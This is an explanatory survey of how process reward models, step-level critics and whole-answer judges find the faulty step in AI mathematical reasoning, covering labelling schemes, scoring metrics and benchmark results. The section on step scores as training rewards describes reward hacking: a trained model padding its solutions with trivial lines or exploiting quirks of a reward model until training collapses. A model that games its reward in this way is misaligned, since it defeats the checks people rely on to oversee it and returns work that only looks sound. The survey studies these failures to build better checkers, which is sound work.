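# Finding the faulty step in AI reasoning with process reward models, step-level critics and whole-answer judges

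## Reasoning traces, logical gaps and the ways to check them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually writes out its working before it answers a hard question. Working that contains a mistake can still lead to the right answer, or to a wrong answer that reads well. Developers therefore build automatic checkers. The simplest compare the final answer with a known correct one. Others read the whole solution and give it a single verdict. Still others, including process reward models and step-level critics, go through the solution step by step and try to find where it goes wrong. Developers use these checkers to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to reward models during training. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also connects them with scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can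 no longer easily check themselves.

Most of the research concerns mathematics. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose it for *The Weakest Link Tells It All* because right and wrong are relatively well defined there, for both single steps and final answers. They are seldom as well defined in a business plan or a medical opinion.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace is the text the model writes on the way to the answer. A step is whatever unit of the trace a checker judges, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a single deduction. Many systems split the text at blank lines. Zheng and colleagues found that models place blank lines so unevenly that one "step" might be an incomplete thought and another a whole argument, so they had a second model redo the breaks and discarded any solution whose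 final answer changed in the process.

A trace can be a finished solution or raw thinking, and the difference affects how it should be checked. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) of thinking per attempt at an olympiad problem. The model nearly always used them all, but the prompt required a written proof without failed attempts or commentary. A false statement in such a proof is an assertion, while in raw thinking it may be a guess that the model later withdraws.

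### A right answer with a lost solution

Suppose the task is to find the largest real number x with x² = 4x, and a model writes:

1. The equation is x² = 4x.
2. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 4.
3. So the largest solution is 4.

The answer is right, but step 2 divides by x, which is valid only when x is not 0, and so it loses the solution x = 0. This doesn't affect the answer when the question asks for the largest solution. If the question asks how many real solutions there are, the same division leads to an answer of one instead of two.

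Step 2 contains a logical gap, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from what the trace has established. Jia and colleagues count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. The second kind of error is often hard to detect from the final answer, because an unsupported conclusion can still be true.

### Kinds of gap

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of ten reasoning models on 200 proof problems into ten types. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also has ten types but divides the failures somewhat differently. Five kinds of failure cover most of what a checker has to find. The example of the unstated premise comes from Kong and colleagues, and the others come from Guo and colleagues.

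- An inference that does not follow: from a < b and c < d, a proof concludes that a − c < b − d. (Take 1 < 2 and 0 < 5; the conclusion would make 1 smaller than −3.)
- An unstated premise: a proof treats a subspace as finite-dimensional, though the problem never grants this.
- A missing case: a proof divides functions into always positive, always zero and always negative, and forgets those that change sign.
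- A theorem used outside its conditions: a proof differentiates a function when all it has is that the function is continuous.
- A claim proved for one instance and then used in general: a proof verifies n = 1, 3 and 5 and declares the result for all positive integers.

In real solutions the gaps are less obvious. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an olympiad solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at one point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases, using a theorem about how sequences spread over an interval, and omitted one case. An open-weight model tested as a checker accepted both steps as correct. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that applies a valid theorem to a wrongly defined graph. The theorem, Hall's, gives the condition under which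 every member of one group can be paired with a different member of another.

The kinds overlap. Dividing by x in the x² = 4x solution can equally be described as relying on an unstated premise (x is not 0) or as missing a case (x = 0). Zheng and colleagues did not ask their annotators to classify each error by type, because they considered this intractable.

### Gaps and harmless omissions

Every written proof omits some steps, so a checker that objects to each omission is useless. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from coherence. If a writer deletes an intermediate line, the next line may become hard to follow, and so less coherent, but still be valid because it can be deduced from the earlier lines.

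Huang and Yang instruct their checker to distinguish critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error is a false statement or fallacy that breaks the proof's chain of reasoning, and the checker must ignore any steps that depend on it. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may well be correct but whose argument is incomplete. The checker notes the gap, assumes the conclusion is true and continues. A proof still fails if it has a major gap that nobody can repair, but they concede that a minor gap may just be concise writing.

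Kong and colleagues similarly distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones. One of their examples is a proof that, among curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof makes a sign-convention error in step 5 that is easy to fix. The fatal error is in step 9, where the proof assumes that the only candidate for a minimum is the minimum, without showing that a minimum exists.

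The inference from x² = 4x to x = 4 is false as it stands because it omits x = 0. That sounds like a critical error, but it can be repaired with one line noting that 0 is also a solution and is smaller than 4. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, reprint a grading prompt that assigns a small penalty for an easily settled edge case and sets the passing score at five points out of seven. The solution could well pass under that rule.

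The border between a missing justification and an error is partly a convention, and benchmarks draw it differently. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only when it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. Its checker flagged an earlier step than the ProcessBench annotators did in 158 solutions at one point in training and in 379 at a later point. The paper attributes most of its shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in labels but did not test that explanation directly.

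When a model rejects a supposedly sound proof, it may therefore be too strict, have found a real error, or simply be wrong. Kong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things such as routine omissions. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) manually checked 20 such rejections by the older GPT-5 on a different benchmark. Nine identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, nine identified minor blemishes, and two were nonsense.

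### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | What it reads | What it returns | Result for the x² = 4x solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The final answer | Match or no match | Pass, because 4 is correct |
| Outcome reward model | The complete solution | One score | Probably a high score |
| Whole-answer judge | The complete solution | One verdict or grade, often with reasons | Pass or fail, depending on how it treats the division |
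| Process reward model (PRM) | The complete solution, divided into steps | A score for each step | If it works, a low score at step 2 |
| Step-level critic | Individual steps or parts, usually with their context | A written examination that names the wrong ones | If it works, a note that step 2 loses x = 0 |

On the counting question, the same reasoning produces "one" instead of "two", so an answer check would mark it wrong but would not locate the error. An answer check also needs a known answer, which a request for a proof does not supply.

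An outcome reward model is trained to score complete solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) explains that the training labels usually come from an automatic check of the final answer. The solution above would therefore be labeled correct in the training data, despite the lost zero.

A whole-answer judge is a language model with a grading prompt, and it needs no special training. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a standard prompt, which defines a correct solution as one that is logically sound and reaches the right answer. The model must write an analysis and end with a single word.

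PRMs return a numerical score for each step. In the design that Jia and colleagues use, the model processes the whole text once, and a small added component outputs a probability at the break after each step. To locate the error, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports the first step that scores below 0.5. With invented scores of 0.97, 0.12 and 0.30 for the three steps above, that would be step 2. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies the step probabilities to get one score for the solution, about 0.03 in this case. A low score at step 2 is far from guaranteed, though, because some PRMs learn from labels derived from final answers.

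A step-level critic writes out its findings. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* includes a "strict grader" prompt for this, in which the model quotes a few sentences, examines them, and repeats until it has covered the whole proof. Huang, Tang and colleagues cut the proof into chunks and review each one separately. They use an any-flag rule, rejecting the proof if any review reports an error.

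The line between whole-answer judges and step-level critics is blurred. In one of the prompts they tested, Mahdavi and colleagues told the model to review each step in sequence and then answer yes or no for the whole. Used this way, the model is a whole-answer judge even if it reads each step carefully.

Writers often use "outcome-based" for two different kinds of method. An answer check doesn't use the reasoning, while a whole-answer judge reads it but gives a single verdict. Outcome reward models add to the confusion because they read the solution, but their labels are usually based only on the final answer. Jia and colleagues describe these models as evaluating only the final answer.

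The two also fail differently. An answer check does not examine the step that divides by x, whereas a judge can find an error and still penalize it too little. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports judges that identified a fatal algebraic error in a proof and then awarded generous partial credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader sometimes labeled a false universal claim as merely "missing justification".

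### Scoring the checkers

Take 100 solutions, of which 80 are sound and 20 flawed, and a checker with these invented results:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Flawed solutions | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that the checker rejects: 10 of 20, or 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound solutions that it rejects: 8 of 80, or 10%. Plain accuracy is 82%, which flatters the checker, since one that accepted everything would score 80%. Many papers therefore report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound items accepted (A) and the detection rate (D):

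balanced F1 = 2AD / (A + D) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, and a checker that accepts everything gets zero.

Precision and recall depend on which class a paper calls positive. Precision is the share of items labeled positive that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive items that are labeled positive. If "flawed" is positive, the checker above has a precision of 10/18 (56%) and a recall of 50%. If "sound" is positive, the same hundred verdicts give a precision of 72/82 (88%) and a recall of 90%. The ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.53 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

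Papers differ on whether sound work or error is the positive class. Pandit and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Huang, Tang and colleagues all treat sound work as positive, so their "true negative rate" is the detection rate, and a "false positive" is a flawed proof accepted as sound. Jia and colleagues treat errors as positive, as does *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols in biology, so a false positive in these papers is a false alarm. The "F1" that Zheng and colleagues report is balanced F1, as Pandit and colleagues point out in a footnote, but *MPBench* (2025) describes it as "negative F1", which is a different quantity.

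Precision also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two very hard problems, all of them flawed. It rejected 41, a detection rate of 85%. It accepted the other seven, so its precision on sound proofs was zero.

### Why the first error is the usual target

In first-error detection, a checker must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. It gets credit on a flawed solution only if it identifies the right step, so balanced F1 is stricter for this task than for judging whether a whole solution is correct.

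The main reason for stopping at the first error is that later steps are hard to label. Zheng and colleagues imagine a solution that computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3, and then does flawless algebra with the 2. It is unclear whether those later steps should count as wrong. Likewise, in the x² = 4x solution, step 3 follows properly from step 2. Pandit and colleagues, who label every step, mark anything that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect, but *BioPRM* does not automatically do so. Stopping at the first error avoids this question. *Let's Verify Step by Step* notes that it also saves labour, because when there is no easily checked answer, anyone checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

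Kong and colleagues object that the first error is often not the one that matters. In the proof about the circle, a first-error label would mark the sign convention in step 5, and a checker could get full credit for finding it while missing the gap in step 9. Their experts therefore record the recoverable errors and, separately, the first fatal one.

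## How process reward models get their labels and scores

A PRM learns what a bad step is from labeled examples, so the errors it catches depend heavily on where the labels came from. People supplied the first labels. Developers have since derived them from final answers, other language models, and the probabilities inside the model they are training. Some of these methods label the division by x in the x² = 4x solution as a good step.

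### Human labels and the first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To train their PRM, they showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a solution by the model, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, defined as a step with incorrect information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. They labelled every step before the mistake as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Their outcome reward model also scored every step, but in training each step's label was whether the solution had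 ended in the right answer.

They then used each reward model to choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem. The final answer was wrong about as often with the PRM (14.1%) as with the outcome model (14.8%). Annotators also checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered solutions per method. They found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions chosen by the PRM, 4.4% of those chosen by the outcome model and 11.4% of those chosen by majority voting. These rates are rough, and they fall to 0.5%, 0.6% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters saw it. By either count, both reward models improved the reasoning over majority voting, and the step labels added little.

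The outcome model did so well because its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset. In short arithmetic problems, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so the two kinds of label usually agree.

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (the competition-style MATH dataset) and far more labels. To qualify, labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They saw the known final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favor one way of solving the problem. They marked a step positive if it was correct, was easy to verify and made progress, neutral if it was fine but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For about 95% of the data, they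 stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because such a solution must contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a small-scale simulation, this made labeling about 2.6 times more data-efficient than picking solutions at random. As a side effect, it mostly skips solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step.

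The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when given 1,860 candidates per problem. It clearly beat the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

That comparison isn't clean, though. The outcome model had trained on randomly sampled solutions, about ten times as much data, while the PRM had trained on the specially selected ones. The researchers therefore ran a controlled version in which the large PRM stood in for the human labelers, and much smaller models trained on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

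- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error;
- one label per solution from the large PRM;
- one label per solution from an answer check.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Single labels from the large PRM also gave better results than those from the answer check, because an answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. So part of step supervision's advantage over ordinary outcome supervision comes from judging the reasoning, and the rest from locating the error. The paper attributes the contrast with Uesato and colleagues' results to scale, because a little step supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision and does better only with more step labels.

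These early experiments scored a reward model by the final answers it selected, apart from the hand-checked solutions in the DeepMind study. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench now test whether the model finds the marked error. The solutions in the early experiments were short, with one thought per line, unlike the long reasoning that current models write. Language models now do most of the labeling, although researchers still train on PRM800K.

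### Labels from completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a "completer". This is a language model that receives the problem and the solution up to a given step, and finishes the solution N times. If a₁, …, a_N are the answers it reaches and a* is the known correct answer, the step gets one of two Monte Carlo labels:

soft label = (number of answers equal to a*) / N

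hard label = 1 if at least one answer equals a*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model is asked how many real solutions x² = 4x has, and it divides both sides by x, which loses the solution x = 0. If six of eight completions from that step recover the lost solution and answer "two", while the other two answer "one", the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1, so the faulty step goes into the training data as correct. If the question asked for the largest solution instead, all eight completions would probably answer 4, and the soft label would also be 1.

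The label measures the chance of still reaching the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that a value model predicts this kind of future success, while a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. They consider value estimates well suited to guiding a search, where the next step should be the one most likely to succeed, but these estimates are the wrong quantity for finding a logical gap.

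The labels go wrong in both directions. If each completion recovers from a flawed step with probability r, the hard rule marks that step correct with probability

1 − (1 − r)^N

With r = 0.1 this is 34% for four completions and 57% for eight. Conversely, if the completer finishes correctly only 5% of the time from a valid opening to a hard problem, all eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the opening then gets the label "incorrect".

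Wang and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Their hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step and less accurate with more. They attributed the decline to false positives, which is consistent with the formula. Larger completers gave better labels overall, but a stronger completer is also more likely to reach the right answer from a flawed step.

Running many completions from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It starts k completions from the midpoint of a solution with a wrong answer. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the algorithm looks for the error in the second half. If none does, it looks in the first half. It then repeats the process on that half, and so on. For M steps, this takes on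 the order of k log M completions instead of kM. With 16 steps and eight completions at each test, that is about 32 completions instead of 128.

The search relies on every test being right, as Luo and colleagues state. Suppose the first error is in step 3 of 16, but one of the eight completions from step 8 happens to reach the right answer. The search then moves to steps 9 to 16 and will wrongly place the first error there. To reduce the noise, the team left out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

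Both groups found that PRMs trained on their automatic labels did better than PRMs trained on PRM800K. In one of OmegaPRM's tests, Google's Gemini Pro wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the PRM's scores weighted a vote among them. The weighted vote solved 69.4% of 500 MATH problems, against 67.6% when the PRM was trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for an unweighted vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that PRM800K does worse because its solutions come from GPT-4 and look different from those of the models they tested. They may be right, but a simpler reason for caution is that these tests measure how well a PRM selects right answers, and a Monte Carlo label is itself an estimate of how likely a right answer is.

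### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, found this out while building their own PRM. They trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each version on two tasks. The first was to pick the best of eight solutions, scored by whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. The second was first-error detection on ProcessBench, scored by balanced F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 100).

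| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight | First-error detection, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labelers, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them than of any other kind. On the Qwen team's own data, Monte Carlo labels were better than a judge's labels for picking answers but worse for finding errors. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both sets of labels were for the same solutions. None of the four versions picked answers as well as a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

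The results behind these averages vary greatly with problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0, against 60.9 for the one trained on the judge's labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.8 and the judge-trained PRM 36.1. The Monte Carlo PRM also accepted only 54% of the sound solutions there, against 95% for the other. This would happen if completers often fail to solve hard problems from valid opening steps, because those steps would then be labelled wrong in the PRM's training data.

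The labels do even worse when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, which an answer check cannot catch. ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%. The two datasets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

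The Qwen team's fix is consensus filtering. They had a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each solution paragraph by paragraph, and kept the solution only if this judge and the Monte Carlo labels put the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all of the judge's labels. In this experiment, the accuracy seems to have come from the judge, and the agreement rule mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

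The filter's drawback is that it leaves the PRM with almost no correctly labeled examples of right answers with flawed reasoning. When a flawed step does not harm the final answer, the completions succeed, so the Monte Carlo method labels the step correct. The filter keeps this false label if the judge also misses the flaw, and drops the example if the judge finds it. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released after filtering a larger dataset found the error in 56.0% of the 259 cases above. Apparently it can learn to recognize bad steps from errors that do change the answer.

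On all of ProcessBench, the released PRM scored 73.5, while the judge that filtered its labels scored 61.2 when prompted directly. A PRM can therefore outperform the judge that filtered its labels.

Researchers agree less on whether to train with hard or soft labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy on individual steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels misrepresent many fully correct steps by giving them a value below 1. They also tried stricter hard rules that require more than one successful completion. Scores on both tests fell as the requirement rose, so the most lenient rule, which requires only one success, worked best.

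### Written rationales, weakest steps and no labels at all

If a judge's labels are better than Monte Carlo labels, it makes sense to train a PRM on the labels of a very strong judge. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) does this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which labeled the training steps as valid or invalid. An open model with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. For each step, this PRM writes a rationale and then gives a verdict of 0 or 1, so it closely resembles a step-level critic, except that it was trained specifically for the task. Its main limitation is that Gemini needs the correct final answer to label the steps, and the finished PRM needs it to check a solution, so the method does not suit requests for a proof.

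A PRM can also learn step scores from final answers alone, without completions. The simplest version adds up or averages the step scores and trains the total to predict whether the answer is right. Jia and colleagues object that this spreads the blame evenly, whichever step caused the failure. Instead, their PRM estimates, after each step t, the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. The whole solution is wrong if any partial solution contains an error, so the natural overall score is the largest p_t.

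Training on the maximum failed, however. The last beginning of a solution is the entire solution, so the PRM could predict the answer from there and output a trivial value everywhere else. It had turned into an outcome reward model. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum that leans towards the largest values without ignoring the rest:

overall error score = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t / α) / Σ_j exp(p_j / α)

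The temperature α controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest values. For invented values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and α = 0.5, the weights are about 0.10, 0.41 and 0.49. The overall score is then 0.78, compared with a plain average of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.9. The score approaches the maximum as α approaches 0, and the average as α grows.

They prove that, if α is small enough, minimizing the expected training loss recovers the true label of every beginning. The proof assumes that sound beginnings occur often enough in sound solutions, relative to how often they occur in flawed ones. This condition may be difficult to meet on very hard problems, where almost every attempt fails. In their experiments, the method beat other PRMs that learn from outcomes, both at finding errors and at selecting answers.

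The proof also assumes that the label of the whole solution is right, but in practice this label comes from checking the final answer. Suppose a solution divides x² = 4x by x and so loses the root x = 0. When the task is to find the largest solution, the answer is still correct, so training lowers the error probability at the division. When the task is to count the solutions, the answer is wrong, and training attributes some of the error to the same division. The PRM can learn that dividing by an unknown is risky only because doing so sometimes leads to wrong answers in other problems. It would not learn to detect a kind of gap that never leads to a wrong answer.

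Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without step labels and final answers altogether. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure how probable a language model finds each sign. For a proposed first error at step j, the score is

log p₁⁺ + … + log p_{j−1}⁺ + log p_j⁻

where p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t. If no step is wrong, the score is the sum of the log p_t⁺ over all steps. Suppose the probability of a plus is 0.95 after step 1 of the x² = 4x solution, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.7 after step 3. In ordinary probabilities, an error at step 1 gets 0.05, at step 2 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and at step 3 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11, while "no error" gets about 0.27. The best guess is step 2.

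This can already be used directly as a judge. The new part is to score many solutions in one long text, so that the guesses for earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, and then train a PRM to produce the guesses with the highest joint score. The scheme needed a correction because the joint score could become spuriously high when every solution had its error at the same position. After training, the PRM checks each solution separately.

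Both the judge and the PRM used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the PRM trained on the solutions in PRM800K with the labels removed. Their balanced F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench was:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

These are large gains for a method that uses no outside information, and they are largest on the hardest problems. But the judge in this comparison only compares the probabilities of two signs. It doesn't write an analysis, which is a step-level critic's main task, so we can't tell from this result whether the PRM would beat the same model with a good critic prompt. Another limit is that the training signal comes from the model's own judgments. If the model consistently mistakes a certain fallacy for a valid step, nothing in the procedure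 will correct the error.

Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their PRM may trail the best supervised ones at locating errors. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because it scored 60.1% at picking the best of eight solutions, while nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The similar scores may also mean that this test does little to distinguish between PRMs. The nine include a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data (60.4%) and the Qwen team's filtered one (60.6%). On ProcessBench, the more relevant test for someone who wants to know which step is wrong, these two scored 31.5 and 73.5 in the Qwen team's evaluation.

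The unsupervised method uses no labels, so it avoids label noise. Other methods keep noisy labels and try to limit the damage. Gadetsky and colleagues mention one, FreePRM (2025), which uses "buffering probabilities" for this purpose.

### From step scores to a verdict

A PRM outputs a score for each step, and the choice of threshold determines which steps count as wrong. With scores of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.90, a threshold of 0.5 passes the solution, while a threshold of 0.8 rejects it at step 2. The large PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored steps slightly too high, so when the researchers used it to label data, they counted a step as wrong if the probability of a negative label exceeded 20%.

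To rank solutions, developers combine the scores into one. Three common choices are the product, the minimum and the last score, and they can disagree. Take two solutions with invented scores:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Solution B | 0.97, 0.65, 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Using the minimum score ranks A higher, because A has no suspicious step. Using the product ranks B slightly higher, because A's ten small doubts lower the product more than B's one serious doubt. Using the last score also ranks B higher, but doesn't directly account for B's weak middle step.

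If each step's score is the probability that the step is correct given the earlier ones, the product of the scores can be read as the probability that every step is correct. Using the product slightly disadvantages long solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found little difference between using the product and using the minimum. When neutral steps counted as positive, scoring by the product gave right answers for 78.2% of the problems and scoring by the minimum for 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

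The product has no such meaning for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. A flawless solution to a hard problem might have a 0.2 chance of success after the first step, 0.5 after the second, 0.8 after the third and 1.0 at the end. The product is then 0.08 and the minimum 0.2, even though every step is correct. The early scores are low only because the problem was not yet solved, and the last score already reflects the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for such PRMs and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels.

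Their evidence for this is mixed. They describe a clear advantage for the last score across several Monte Carlo PRMs, but their detailed results for three public ones show no such advantage. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* got 64.1% with the last score, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum. The product was best for the other two, and beat the last score by nearly two points in one case. Gadetsky and colleagues, who did not train their PRM on Monte Carlo labels, found the last score marginally better than the product.

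Using only the last step's score also defeats much of the purpose of a PRM, since it reduces the step scores to a single judgment at the end of the solution. Some PRMs behave like this even when the developer uses the lowest step score instead. In four public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Such a PRM is in practice largely an outcome reward model. They attribute this to the habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection, where only the final answer counts.

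### Step scores as training rewards

Developers also use step scores to train the model that writes the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces solutions, a reward scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the reward scores some bad solutions too highly, training will tend to make those more likely too.

In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for training a model that had seen only five worked examples. When they rewarded only correct final answers, 12.4% of the right-answer solutions contained wrong steps. When they used an outcome reward model's scores as the reward, 5.5% did. They also trained a model that had first learned from human-written solutions. For that model, step-level rewards from a PRM had no advantage, as 3.8% of right-answer solutions had wrong steps, compared with 3.4% with the outcome model. A learned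 judgment of the reasoning evidently helped, whether or not it came from step labels. Wang and colleagues did find that rewarding each step improved final-answer accuracy more, raising a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a single reward at the end raised it to 31.3%.

How step scores are combined matters even more here than in ranking. If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, three good steps at 0.9 give 2.7, and ten trivially true lines at 0.99 add another 9.9, so the model can learn to pad. If the reward is the lowest step score, padding adds nothing. Partly for this reason, PURE, the training method used in the 2026 experiments of Gadetsky and colleagues, uses an approximate minimum. Its developers say this delays reward hacking, in which the model exploits quirks of the PRM instead of reasoning better, but cannot prevent it while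 the PRM is the only source of reward.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with different rewards: an answer check, their unsupervised PRM, and a supervised PRM with the same architecture, trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The supervised PRM was easy to exploit, and training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Both mathematics models completed training with the unsupervised PRM without signs of reward hacking. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit both PRMs, and mixing in answer checks for 10% of the data did not fully prevent this.

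The smaller mathematics model's accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks, was 43.2% with the answer check as reward, 45.8% with the supervised PRM (measured before the collapse) and 47.3% with the unsupervised PRM. The larger model averaged 52.6% with the answer check and 54.3% with the unsupervised PRM. So step scores can be a better reward than the answer check, even when accuracy is judged by the final answer. Oddly, the PRM trained on human labels was the more fragile of the two, and Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why.

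Scoring a solution by its lowest step score protects against padding, but a solution that contradicts itself can still score high. For example, a solution might deduce in line 4 that n is even and in line 14, from a different relation, that n is odd, then use whichever result is convenient. Each deduction looks correct next to the steps around it. A PRM processes all the earlier text before it scores a step, so it could detect the conflict, but only if it has been trained to compare a step with much earlier ones. Monte Carlo labels would not train it to do this as long as the completions still reach the right answer. The accuracies above count only final answers, so they would not show whether training had made such solutions more common.

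## What theory says about verdicts on wholes and on steps

Answer checks, outcome reward models and whole-answer judges give one verdict per solution. If a solution counts as sound only when every step is sound, a correct verdict of "sound" means that all the steps are sound. A verdict of "flawed" gives much less information about any particular step. Suppose each step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. Learning that a 10-step solution is flawed raises the probability that step 4 is wrong from 2% to about 11% (0.02 / (1 − 0.98¹⁰)). In a 30-step solution, it rises to only 4.4%. An answer check gives even less information, because a right answer doesn't guarantee that the steps are sound, as the x² = 4x example showed.

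Many verdicts together contain more information than one. Suppose a solution that uses arguments A and B fails, while one that uses A and C passes. If only solutions with no faulty argument pass, A is sound and B must be at fault. Jia and colleagues, whose PRM learns step scores from final answers, treat this problem as multiple-instance learning, which is also used to find the abnormal region in a slide image when only the whole slide has a label. This approach needs arguments to appear in different combinations. If A and B always appear together and fail, we can't tell from any number of verdicts which one is faulty.

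### How much outcome labels can teach

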